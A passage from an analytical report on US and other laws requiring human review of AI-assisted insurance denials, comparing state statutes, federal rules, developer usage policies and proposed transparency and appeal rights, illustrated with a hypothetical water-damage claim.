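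Both laws leave some room for quick reviews. The reviewer has to consider the patient's history only "as applicable", and an insurer might argue that the history doesn't apply when its policy excludes a routine test for the diagnosis on the claim. Neither law requires the reviewer to open the original record, so a doctor who reads an AI-made summary could claim to have considered the history. If the summary left out the decisive fact, she would miss it while following the rule. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) repeats the law's requirements without addressing either problem.

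The human review rule in the Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026) covers only downcoding, where an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. Since July 1, 2026, an insurer can't use an automated tool as the sole basis for downcoding on grounds of medical necessity unless someone has reviewed the patient's medical record. The reviewer can be any "employee or contractor of the insurer", so a billing clerk with no medical training would qualify. For prior authorization denials, the law requires only that the insurer disclose its use of AI.

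Under California's law, software also may not "delay" care on the basis of medical necessity. Read literally, this ban could cover the common practice of approving clear requests automatically while doubtful ones wait for a doctor. Washington's law mostly avoids this problem because it allows algorithms to process and approve requests, and prohibits AI only as the "sole means" of delay.

### Laws that require independent judgment

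Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since the end of June 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to "individually review" each denial based on medical necessity. The director must use "independent medical judgment" and may not rely solely on recommendations "from any other source". The word "individually" would rule out approving denials in batches, as the patients suing Cigna allege its doctors did.

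Arizona's law does not mention AI. An earlier version banned using AI to deny claims, according to a summary from the Arizona House of Representatives. The Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims* still describes the enacted law as stopping insurers from letting AI make the final decision.

The broader wording may be an improvement, because it covers a nurse's note or a vendor's advice as well as software, and in the Dutch experiments people followed human advice about as readily as an algorithm's. It also leaves an insurer no reason to argue that its system isn't AI. Cigna, for example, denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". That argument wouldn't help Cigna under California's law either, which covers any "other software tool". But Iowa's rule applies only to "artificial intelligence-based" systems and might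 not cover a written rule that compares billing codes.

The Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) adopts Arizona's test for prior authorization from January 1, 2027. As an exception, reviewers who consult a specialist because they don't know the patient's condition don't have to exercise independent medical judgment. They still can't rely solely on someone else's recommendation, so it is unclear what they are supposed to add.

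It is also hard to prove from an approval alone that the doctor judged the case independently. Neither state requires a record of what the doctor read, or requires her to form a view before seeing the recommendation, although the experiments support that order.

The answers in the last column of the table are readings of the wording, and a court or regulator could disagree with them.

| State | Applies from | What the law demands | Would a one-second approval comply? |
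|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 1, 2025 | A competent professional considers the recommendation, history and circumstances | No |
| Texas | Plans issued or renewed from January 1, 2026 | Software doesn't make the denial "wholly or partly" | Unclear |
| Washington | June 11, 2026 | Much the same as California, for prior authorization | No |
| Arizona | After June 30, 2026 | Individual review and independent medical judgment | Probably not |
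| Indiana | July 1, 2026 | Any employee or contractor reviews the record before downcoding | No |
| Iowa | July 1, 2026; specialist rules from January 1, 2027 | AI isn't the sole basis; later, a specialist decides and signs | Possibly |
| Georgia | January 1, 2027 | A clinical peer participates | Possibly |
| Utah | January 1, 2027 | Independent medical judgment, with an exception | Probably not |

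An Oklahoma bill described by Mondaq (2026) comes even closer to requiring only a signature. A qualified professional would have to review each determination, but the bill wouldn't require independent judgment or stop the professional from relying on the AI's output. A Pennsylvania bill would require the reviewer to examine the patient's records, document the assessment and exercise judgment independent of the AI. Both bills were still pending in July 2026, according to National Law Review.

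### Who learns that software was used

Arizona, Georgia, Iowa and Texas require human review but don't require anyone to tell the patient about the software. In Texas, though, the regulator can look into how insurers use their systems.

| State | What patients learn about the software | What doctors learn | What the regulator can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Written policies, on request | The same | Policies, and the tool itself on inspection |
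| Texas | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Any use of automated systems in these reviews, at any time |
| Washington | The reviewer's credentials, but not whether AI was used | The same | AI policies, and the share of denials that AI aided |
| Indiana | That AI was used in a denial or downcoding (recipient not specified) | The same | No AI-specific power in the new chapter |
| Utah | That the insurer uses AI in its reviews | The same, for doctors in its network | The same |
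| Arizona, Georgia, Iowa | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | No AI-specific reporting |

Utah's disclosure duty reaches the most people, since an insurer must notify the state, its network doctors and all its customers, and post a notice on its website. But a patient can't learn from a general notice whether software played a part in her denial. Indiana's wording is more useful because it appears to require disclosure when AI is used in a particular denial.

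Texas nearly went further than either. The committee version of its bill would have required insurers to disclose in each explanation of benefits, the statement of what they paid and why, whether AI was used anywhere in the claims process and to describe in plain language how they used it. The final law contains neither requirement. It does require insurers to both describe their screening criteria and name the source, when previously they could choose one.

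The laws differ in what regulators can inspect, which could matter for sign-off. An insurer will presumably write in its policies that a doctor considers every case, but an inspector needs the tool and the case logs to check whether that happens. Texas lets its commissioner audit the "use" of automated systems, which should include logs if the insurer keeps them. Washington's audit power is narrower and covers the insurer's "policies and procedures" for using AI. The rules on reviewers in these eight laws don't require insurers to record how long a reviewer spent on a case or which documents she opened.

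In California, the treating doctor receives the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the denial, and can call to ask what that person read. From 2027, a reviewer in Iowa must sign their reasons, but the insurer must leave identifying details out of the statement about the reviewer's qualifications.

### Bills that failed

Florida's House Bill 527 died in the Rules Committee in March 2026. According to Mondaq, it would have allowed AI only as an assistant and banned decisions to pay or deny a claim based solely on AI. If that summary is exact, including payments in the ban was a flaw, because insurers would have had to stop paying clear claims automatically and customers would have waited for a person to approve them.

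The Louisiana Senate withdrew a more demanding bill in May. The bill's text would have required a physician who "personally reviewed the medical record" to sign a denial. According to the Louisiana Legislature's digest, patients who appealed could have obtained copies of all documents relevant to any AI used in the decision, and the insurer could not have used AI again in later reviews.

A patient could have used those documents to look for the kind of omission that led to Dolan's denial. None of the eight laws gives patients an equivalent right to see what the software extracted or recommended.

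### Medicare Advantage

Federal law largely prevents states from regulating how Medicare Advantage plans decide coverage, so patients in those plans depend on federal rules. Since 2024, those rules have required plans to base medical necessity decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. Before a plan denies care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other appropriate professional with relevant expertise must review the request.

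In a February 2024 memo to plans, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, explained how this applies to software. A plan may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but it can't end coverage based on the prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient's condition. The patients suing UnitedHealth say something close to this should have happened.

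A doctor who approved a denial after one second would have trouble showing that she had considered the patient's circumstances. But the rules don't require the plan to tell the patient what an algorithm predicted, so the patient would find it hard to spot a violation. CMS proposed further rules specifically on AI in late 2024 but left them out of the version it finalised in April 2025.

### Prior authorization in traditional Medicare

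Traditional Medicare has required prior authorization for very few services. In January 2026, CMS began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private technology companies use AI and other tools to review prior authorization requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and arthroscopic surgery for knee osteoarthritis. A doctor can skip the request, but a company will then review the claim before Medicare pays it.

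The companies can approve requests with software, but a licensed clinician has to make any decision to refuse. Many private insurers describe the same division of labour. Arizona, Texas and Washington have their own laws on human review, which govern private insurers and other health plans, not Medicare.

CMS pays each company a share of the spending it averts, adjusted for its performance on quality measures. In a hypothetical case where the share is 15% and a procedure costs $8,000, the company would earn up to $1,200 from a refusal that stands and nothing from an approval. The clinician who signs the refusal works for or under that company, so her signature is a weaker safeguard than it would be if the company earned the same either way.

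There is a reasonable case for checking these services. CMS says that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, and changes in patients' wounds are unlikely to explain that increase. A doctor whose request fails can resubmit it any number of times. But a formal appeal is available only after Medicare has refused to pay a claim, so the provider may have to treat the patient first and risk not getting paid.

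An audit like the inspector general's review of Medicare Advantage denials would better show whether the pilot works. Savings alone can't show this, because wrongly refusing necessary care also saves money.

### Employer plans and ERISA

Many working-age Americans get health insurance through an employer. ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, overrides state laws that relate to employer plans, except laws that regulate insurance. A state's rules on human review can therefore apply when an employer buys a policy from an insurer.

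Large employers often pay for their workers' care themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. ERISA doesn't let states treat these self-funded plans as insurers, so the exception doesn't apply to them. More than half of workers with employer coverage are in such plans. Two workers in Seattle could have cards from the same insurance company and receive denials from the same software, but Washington's law might protect only one of them. One of the seven state laws in Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) expressly excludes self-funded ERISA plans.

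ERISA also limits what patients can recover in court, even if their employer bought a policy. In the Supreme Court's main decision on this, Aetna Health v. Davila (2004), two patients had sued for their injuries under a Texas law that required insurers to use ordinary care in coverage decisions. Aetna had refused to pay for the painkiller that Juan Davila's doctor prescribed, and he took a cheaper one and was hospitalized with internal bleeding. A Cigna nurse had decided that Ruby Calad should go home a day after surgery, and complications sent her back to the hospital. The court held unanimously that ERISA displaced their claims.

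A patient can still sue under ERISA for the benefit the plan owed, and a court may award lawyers' fees. If an insurer wrongly refuses a $20,000 operation and the delay costs the patient $100,000 in lost wages and further treatment, she can expect to recover at most the $20,000 and the fees. An insurer that loses such a case pays roughly what it originally owed, so it has little financial reason to spend more on careful reviewers. Regulators can still penalise it if a state law applies.

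Under federal claims rules, patients in employer plans whose claims are denied can get free copies of everything relevant to the claim, an advantage the new state laws don't offer. "Relevant" covers documents submitted, considered or generated in making the decision, even if the plan didn't rely on them. An AI-made summary, score or recommended denial should qualify, though an insurer might dispute that or might not have kept it. An appeal must be decided by someone who is neither the first reviewer nor that reviewer's subordinate, and who doesn't defer to the first decision. If the case depends on medical judgment, that person must consult an appropriate health professional.

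### Attempts to override state AI laws

In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year pause on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump tried to limit those laws by executive order instead. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for a proposed federal law to override those that conflict with national policy. The proposal was to spare some areas, such as child safety, but the order didn't list insurance among them.

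An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so insurers still have to follow these laws unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute usually doesn't override state insurance regulation unless it specifically concerns insurance. A broad federal law on AI might therefore leave California's rules in place, though Congress could settle the question by stating in the law whether it applies to insurance.

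Arizona's law would be especially hard to challenge as AI regulation because it requires medical directors to use their own judgment and would apply equally if every recommendation came from a nurse. A state that expected a preemption challenge would have good reason to copy its wording.

### Home insurance and credit

None of the state laws above would help Dolan, because they concern health coverage. For home and car insurance, most of the specific guidance comes from a model bulletin that the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, adopted in December 2023. About half the states had issued a version of it by 2025. The bulletin states that existing laws against unfair practices apply to decisions made with AI. It also says insurers should have a written programme for managing their AI systems, including those they buy, and should give regulators documents on request.

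The bulletin says that controls should reflect the risk to consumers, and that one factor is how far people are involved in the final decision. An insurer could easily use a handler's signature to justify lighter controls on the software that classified Dolan's claim, however little the handler had read. Insurers should also have procedures for telling affected consumers that they use AI. The bulletin is guidance about what regulators expect, so it gives Dolan no new right to sue.

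Lenders have a more precise duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, they must give rejected applicants the specific principal reasons or tell them how to get those reasons. Saying that an applicant missed a qualifying score isn't enough. The duty applies whether a person, a model or both made the decision, so a lender can't avoid it by adding a token reviewer. This is a clear advantage over Article 22 in Europe, where a finding of human involvement can remove the customer's rights.

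Federal credit-reporting law also requires insurers to give notice, but only when they use a consumer report against someone in underwriting (deciding whether to offer coverage and at what price).

### What AI developers require

Developers of general-purpose AI models set their own conditions for insurers. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including insurance, without human review. They don't specify who must do the review or what it involves, so a one-second approval might satisfy the wording.

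Anthropic's usage policy, in the version that took effect in September 2025, is more specific and treats underwriting, claims processing and coverage decisions as high-risk uses. It requires that a professional qualified in the field review the output before it becomes final and that customers be told about the AI. But these requirements apply only when the model's output goes to consumers, not to dealings between businesses. A denial letter that Claude drafts and a handler sends would seem to be covered, but a summary that only the handler reads might not be, even if it determines the outcome.

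Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, as revised in December 2024, allows automated decisions in insurance and other high-risk areas if there is human supervision. Someone who monitors a system without reading individual files could arguably provide this supervision, so Google's condition looks easier to meet than the other two.

These terms are agreements between a developer and its business customers. A developer can cut off an insurer that breaks them, but it has little way of knowing whether a claims handler opened the plumber's report. Dolan isn't a party to the agreement and would probably have no claim under it. The terms also cover only the developers' own products, so they don't apply to a written rule like Cigna's PxDx.

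## Which transparency and appeal rights the evidence supports

To make appeals like Ruth Dolan's more useful, a law would have to specify what the insurer sends her, who reads her appeal and what happens if she wins. Kaminski and Urban (2021) treat this as a design problem in *The Right to Contest AI*. They argue that people in the United States should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to controls on whole systems.

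Lawmakers can write a right to contest decisions as a rule, which fixes details such as deadlines in advance, or as a standard, which leaves the details to someone else. They can also choose whether to provide only a procedure for challenges or to add grounds on which a challenge should succeed. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure only | The insurer must answer an appeal within 30 days | Customers can contest a denial |
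| Procedure and grounds | The insurer must answer within 30 days, and must pay if it overlooked a document that proves the claim | Customers can contest a denial, and win if it was unreasonable |

A standard can adapt to different kinds of insurance, but in practice the insurer often fills in the details. The Fair Credit Billing Act, which Kaminski and Urban use as a case study, gives American credit card customers something closer to a rule. A customer who disputes a charge in writing within 60 days must get an acknowledgement within 30 days and an answer within 90, and the card issuer can't try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. Law360 (2024) reports that the law is attractive to people who sue, often without a lawyer, because it focuses on the procedure the creditor followed. Dolan, too, could prove a missed deadline far more easily than she could prove what her handler was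 thinking.

Card companies also run private dispute systems. Morriss and Korosec, in *Private Dispute Resolution in the Card Context*, attribute their low cost partly to rigid deadlines and payments for producing information. An insurance law could similarly make an insurer pay the customer a small fee if it doesn't produce the claim file on time. But insurance disputes are often harder than card disputes, so a very short deadline could lead to careless answers.

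*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises a six-part sequence from Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021): a decision, notice of the decision, notice that the person can contest it, an explanation, a way to file a challenge, and a review. Dolan's insurer could claim to have all six, and she would still lose if the second handler read the same summary. The article also discusses Almada's idea that people should be able to contest design choices before a system is in use. If the insurer had shown its form to a few plumbers before using it, one would probably have asked where to record the broken part.

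### Notice that software was used

In August 2026, the consumer group NCLC (2026) asked a committee of the US House of Representatives to consider giving customers of financial firms the right to know when a firm has used an AI model in a decision against them, to get the specific reasons for the decision, and to dispute it. Notice is still uncommon in health insurance, where Mello and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors and hospitals when they have used AI.

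A notice costs almost nothing and can matter in court. Bellovin's *Contestability* describes a 2017 case about an algorithm that allocated home care, which Arkansas lost because the state had not given proper notice.

There is little evidence that notice alone helps anyone find an error. Randall Rentsch's complaint against Cigna alleged that his denial letter named PxDx, but it took him seven years to understand what that meant. A notice might lead Dolan to complain about computers when she should be asking about the fitting. Once most insurers use AI somewhere in their claims process, nearly every letter will carry the same notice and customers will start to ignore it.

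Huang and Grote (2026) report in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that some philosophers also object to holding algorithms to a higher standard than human decision-makers. This is a fair objection to rights that apply only to AI. A customer needs to see the facts just as much when a handler misreads the claim without using any software. The simplest answer is to give the more useful rights below to everyone who receives a denial, so that insurers and customers would also not have to argue about what counts as AI.

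### The facts behind the decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should persuade a decision-maker, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. They argue that common AI explanations can show that a model makes errors on cases similar to the person's, but not that it was wrong about that person. Better evidence would be a wrong fact in the file, a relevant fact that the system ignored, or disagreement among equally good models.

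A right to see and correct personal data would help a customer if the software had recorded their new pipes as 40 years old. That right wouldn't be enough for Dolan, because every entry on her form is true. She needs a right to add a fact and have someone consider it.

In a simplified version of the formula that Freiesleben and colleagues use, x stands for the facts on the form, E for the missing fact, and t for the threshold above which the insurer refuses a claim. The missing fact should overturn the refusal if

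P(seepage | x) > t, but P(seepage | x and E) ≤ t

Suppose t is 80% and Dolan's score of 83% is a true probability. If the form also recorded that the fitting had split, the probability might fall to 10%, and the insurer would pay.

The same problem arises in health insurance. Stanford Health Policy notes that tools for assessing when a patient can safely leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have data about the patient's support at home. A patient who lives alone could say so if she knew the tool lacked this information.

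Comparing models is less useful here. Suppose an insurer trains 100 equally good models, and 70 would refuse a claim while 30 would pay it. At least 30 models are wrong whichever answer the facts on the form support, so the customer would learn that the decision was close. But training and checking extra models costs money, and all 100 would use the same incomplete form about Dolan's kitchen, so they could easily all give the same wrong answer.

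Both papers also propose letting people test a limited number of "what if" questions on the model. Huang and Grote suggest this partly because a single explanation of what would have changed the result is a poor way to detect errors in the data. Dolan could ask what would happen without the staining, but she couldn't ask about the split fitting because the form has no field for it.

Freiesleben and colleagues accept that answering every customer who sends new evidence could be expensive, but argue that if a firm can't afford to support challenges, it may not be right to automate the decision. Dolan's insurer could reduce the cost by asking customers to identify the document and sentence they think it missed.

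### Fraud and trade secrets

Insurers can reasonably worry that fraudsters will learn the rules. If people find out that a brown patch in a photograph sends a claim to a handler, some will crop it out. "What if" questions are especially risky because a dishonest customer could use them to find out which false story would get a claim paid.

Showing customers the facts that software took from their documents is much safer, because they already know what they sent. Stating what the policy would cover also reveals little, since they already have the policy. An insurer could reasonably withhold its thresholds and fraud signals, such as a photograph that also appears in someone else's claim. But fraud signals can be wrong, as Michigan's false accusations showed, so an independent reviewer should be able to see anything withheld from the customer.

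Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold facts about a claim. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* describes law professor Jennifer Oliva's argument that such secrecy effectively keeps outside experts from validating coverage algorithms. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that full data and repeated access to a model may expose a company's methods. But a list of facts about Dolan's kitchen is hardly a trade secret, and she can see what is missing from the list without the source code. A regulator or court can examine the code in confidence if a dispute depends on it.

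### The recommendation, the reasons and the record

*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) reports that explanations fully support a challenge only when they justify the result, not when they just describe how the system reached it. "Staining raised your score" only describes how the system reached its result. If the explanation were instead "The staining shows that water leaked for months", Dolan could answer that her plumber blamed an old dripping tap for the stain.

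Customers should also see the original recommendation and the handler's reason for accepting it. Students in an experiment caught more flawed suggestions when they had to give reasons, although many of the reasons were poor. Handlers who know customers will read their reasons may write bland, defensive ones, or let the software write them. An automatic log of the documents each handler opened is therefore also useful and takes the handler no time.

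The insurer also needs to keep the data, rules and software version it used to make the decision. If it updates the model in March and Dolan appeals in April, the new version might classify her claim correctly, and without the old version nobody could work out why it had not. If a language model writes the summary, the insurer should save that summary, because the model might write a different one on a second attempt.

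Storing a few pages per claim is cheap. An insurer may worry more about keeping sensitive data for longer and creating evidence that people who sue could use against it. But if its reviewers do their job, a record can also help the insurer prove it. Uber learned this in Amsterdam, when it couldn't show what its reviewers had contributed.

### A second reader who judges first

Mello and colleagues want health insurers to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that professionals assess complex ones without its help. The experiments on judging first support this idea, which would also protect people who never appeal.

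Mello and colleagues acknowledge that insurers would save less time. Suppose the software at Dolan's insurer proposes to refuse 10 of a handler's 70 daily files, and a second reader needs 20 minutes for each. That adds 200 minutes, almost half of a handler's seven-hour day. An insurer could limit the extra work by starting with large claims or a random sample.

The second reader will also make mistakes. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 denials, the first handler accepts them all, and 100 are wrong. Suppose also that a second reader, who doesn't see the software's proposal, would pay 80 of those 100 claims but would wrongly pay 90 of the 900 that the insurer should refuse. The table compares three ways of handling these claims, assuming in the last row that a third person resolves nine in ten disagreements correctly.

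| Procedure | Wrong denials | Wrong payments | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second reader | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Pay whenever the second reader would pay | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| Send the 170 disagreements to a third person | 28 | 9 | 37 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why an insurer should treat a disagreement as a reason to look at the case again, without assuming that the second reader is right. In this example, looking again could also correct many more wrong denials than appeals alone. If 12 of the 100 wrongly refused customers appealed and all won, 88 wrong denials would remain.

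A complete ban on AI summaries may go too far. A medical reviewer with 300 pages to read might do better with a search tool than without one, as the students in the Los Angeles court trial did. An insurer could let her search the original records, require her to record her own view, and only then show her the software's evidence, though that sequence would need to be tested separately.

Attestation is also only a promise by the insurer, so a regulator would need the logs to check it.

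### Payment during an appeal

Winning an appeal is less useful to a patient who has already had to leave a nursing facility. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer a hearing before they cut off someone's welfare payments. In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), it allowed officials to stop disability benefits before a full hearing, after weighing the person's interest, the risk of a mistake, the value of extra safeguards and the burden on the government. Kaminski and Urban draw on this due process tradition for their proposed right.

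The same reasoning gives a rough test for insurance. If p is the chance that the denial is wrong, H the harm of wrongly stopping care, and C the cost of care that the insurer didn't owe and can't recover, it makes sense to continue paying when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

If the chance of error (p) is 30%, the harm is worth $10,000 and the cost is $3,000, the left side is $3,000 and the right side is $2,100, so payment should continue. High reversal rates for nursing care suggest that p may be large for those decisions. But those rates only cover patients who chose to appeal, and guaranteed payment would encourage people with weaker cases to appeal too.

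Insurers could fairly object that some patients would appeal only to stay longer. Giving insurers a short deadline to answer would limit that cost. Making patients repay the cost of the extra care if they lose, as Medicaid sometimes can, would discourage weak appeals, but it would also scare poorer patients away from making good ones.

Dolan's insurer has no regular payment to continue. The nearest equivalent would be paying to dry out the kitchen during the dispute, so that the damage doesn't get worse.

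### Independent review

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends that private firms have an internal appeal unit separate from the staff who made the decision. Customers could then go to an ombudsman, a tribunal or a regulator. The paper also recommends that appeals be easy to file and that people be told their rights in plain language.

The UK Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5047751* shows what an outsider can add to a claim decision, though it doesn't mention AI. A couple noticed their kitchen worktops bubbling and made a claim. Their insurer, Ageas, registered it as accidental damage because nobody had identified a leak at that point. It refused to pay, first citing an exclusion for gradual damage and later one for dampness that applied to accidental damage.

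The ombudsman read the kitchen fitter's report, which traced the water to loose plumbing under the sink, and asked Ageas why it had chosen that classification. He agreed that the damage was gradual but found that the owners couldn't reasonably have known about it, so Ageas could not fairly rely on the exclusions. He told Ageas to reconsider the claim and pay £150 in compensation.

He also explained that a policyholder must show an insured loss, and the insurer must then show that an exclusion applies. This makes Dolan's task easier, because her insurer would have to use her file to prove gradual seepage. *DRN-5738485*, another Financial Ombudsman Service decision, takes the same approach to gradual damage and draws on the insurer's claims notes.

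Independent review doesn't always favour the customer. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5090170*, the owners had to show that a water tank's damage was sudden, but the plumber's report gave no timescale, and they lost. A good denial letter would tell customers that this kind of detail matters, so they could ask the plumber for it before appealing.

Independent review is a good last resort, but its main drawback is delay, even when the problem is a missing sentence. The couple with the bubbling worktops reported the damage in January 2024 and had until 30 December to accept a ruling that still only required Ageas to reconsider. They had not been able to repair the kitchen.

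### Published rates and similar cases

Michelle Mello and colleagues want insurers to look beyond basic measures such as speed and denial rates, and want regulators to require figures on how AI affects outcomes. Mello told Stanford Health Policy that insurers complain of being wrongfully vilified but haven't shared the information that would support their claims about AI's benefits.

Published override and reversal rates would help outsiders spot large changes, but outsiders can learn little about errors from these rates alone. Insurers should therefore publish them alongside the error rate from a random audit of denials. Auditing 400 files a year at 30 minutes each would take 200 hours, which is manageable for a large insurer.

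When an audit or appeal reveals a fault in the system, other people have probably received the same wrong answer. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that one challenge can uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run. The law review article *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for giving groups of affected people their own right to contest AI systems.

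A duty to reopen cases needs a clear trigger, such as an appeal that reveals a fault affecting many claims rather than one handler's misreading of a photograph. A form with no field for a broken part, for example, affects every water claim. If Dolan's appeal exposed the missing field, the insurer could search its past refusals for documents that mention a split, burst or cracked part. If it found 300, rereading them at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours, and customers who had never appealed might get paid.

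Insurers could object that they need to close their books eventually and that reopening old claims is expensive. A time limit of a few years would address most of this objection. The possible cost of reopening claims would also give insurers a reason to test a form before using it.

### Oliva's proposal to regulate the software

Even with all these rights, customers would still have to challenge mistakes one at a time. Oliva's model Algorithm Validation Act for US states, described in Monahan's *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (2026), would require specialised state offices to validate coverage algorithms before insurers can use them and monitor them afterwards. Data scientists, health researchers and civil rights lawyers would staff these offices. Vendors would have to disclose enough to support patients' appeals, and people could sue to enforce the law.

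The duties would fall on the companies that sell the software, because ERISA makes it hard for states to regulate employers' health plans. Oliva argues that her law would resemble ordinary product safety law, which ERISA doesn't displace. She accepts that courts might disagree, but says the law would then still cover many other plans, including those employers buy from insurers.

That fallback has limited use because it leaves out the self-funded plans that cover most workers with employer insurance. Oliva also says states could regulate Medicare Advantage plans, which is doubtful because federal law limits state regulation of them. Monahan leaves unclear what would happen when an insurer builds its own tool without an outside vendor.

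Testing software in advance is still a good idea and fits Green's argument that institutions should prove a system works before using it. Testing could have caught a form like Dolan's if the testers had compared the form with the original documents. But they would also need to test the reviewers, since even mostly accurate software can mislead people on the cases it gets wrong.

*Algorithms Deny Humans Health Care* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) describes an earlier proposal in which Oliva argued that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could already regulate coverage algorithms as medical devices. Some devices are exempt from that oversight if a provider can independently review the basis for a recommendation, which requires the manufacturer to describe the inputs. The exemption would give vendors a reason to disclose the facts that patients and doctors need.

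Critics often object that such laws stifle innovation. Oliva replies that if testing makes a clinically unsound algorithm unprofitable, "that is a regulatory success". That argument is convincing for bad tools, but slow or expensive testing could also delay good ones, including those that approve clear requests quickly. A lighter test for software that can only approve requests would reduce such delays.

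### Two letters to Ruth Dolan

Dolan's insurer might send the following letter under a weak law that requires only notice that AI was used, human approval, a reason for the decision and a right to appeal.

> We are unable to pay your claim for water damage. The information we hold indicates that gradual seepage caused the damage, and your policy does not cover this.
>
> We used artificial intelligence to help assess your claim. A member of our claims team made the final decision.
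>
> You have 60 days to ask us to reconsider, and you can include any additional information with your request.

A stronger law would require a letter more like this one.

> We have refused your claim because we believe that water leaked gradually, which your policy does not cover. We relied on staining on the back of your sink cabinet and on the age of your plumbing. We would have paid if a pipe or fitting had failed suddenly, but we have no record that this happened. If a document you have already sent shows that it did, tell us which one. You do not need to send it again. Software proposed this decision and an employee approved it. The enclosed file lists every fact the software recorded and every document the employee opened. If you appeal, a person who has not seen the software's proposal will read your original documents. You can then go to an independent reviewer.

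The appeal files would differ as well.

| | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the software recorded | Not included | A dozen entries with their sources, none about the condition of the broken part |
| Software's proposal | Not included | "Gradual seepage", with the software version and date |
| Handler's reason | Not included | "Staining visible, so long-term leak" |
| Documents the handler opened | Not included | The summary and one photograph |
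| General material | The exclusion, and a page about the insurer's use of AI | The exclusion, and the summary the handler saw |

If Dolan received the weak letter, she would probably send the plumber's report again, and she could easily get the same answer. The invitation to send "additional information" would not help her, because the insurer already has the document that proves her case.

With the strong letter, she would see that the insurer has no record of a sudden failure and remember that the plumber described one. The file would confirm that the form leaves out the broken fitting and that her handler never opened the report. Her appeal could be a single sentence: "The plumber's report says the fitting split clean through." Whoever read the appeal would have to open the report to answer her.

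The insurer might still argue that a burst in old, dripping plumbing isn't "sudden", and an independent reviewer might have to settle that, but the dispute would at least be about what happened in her kitchen.

Most of the benefit comes from the list of facts and the sentence about what the insurer would have paid for. An insurer could add both to the weak letter without changing its software. Some people would use them less well than Dolan because they are ill or find official letters hard to follow. A regulator could test the two letters by giving volunteers the documents from an invented claim like hers and counting how many find the split fitting.
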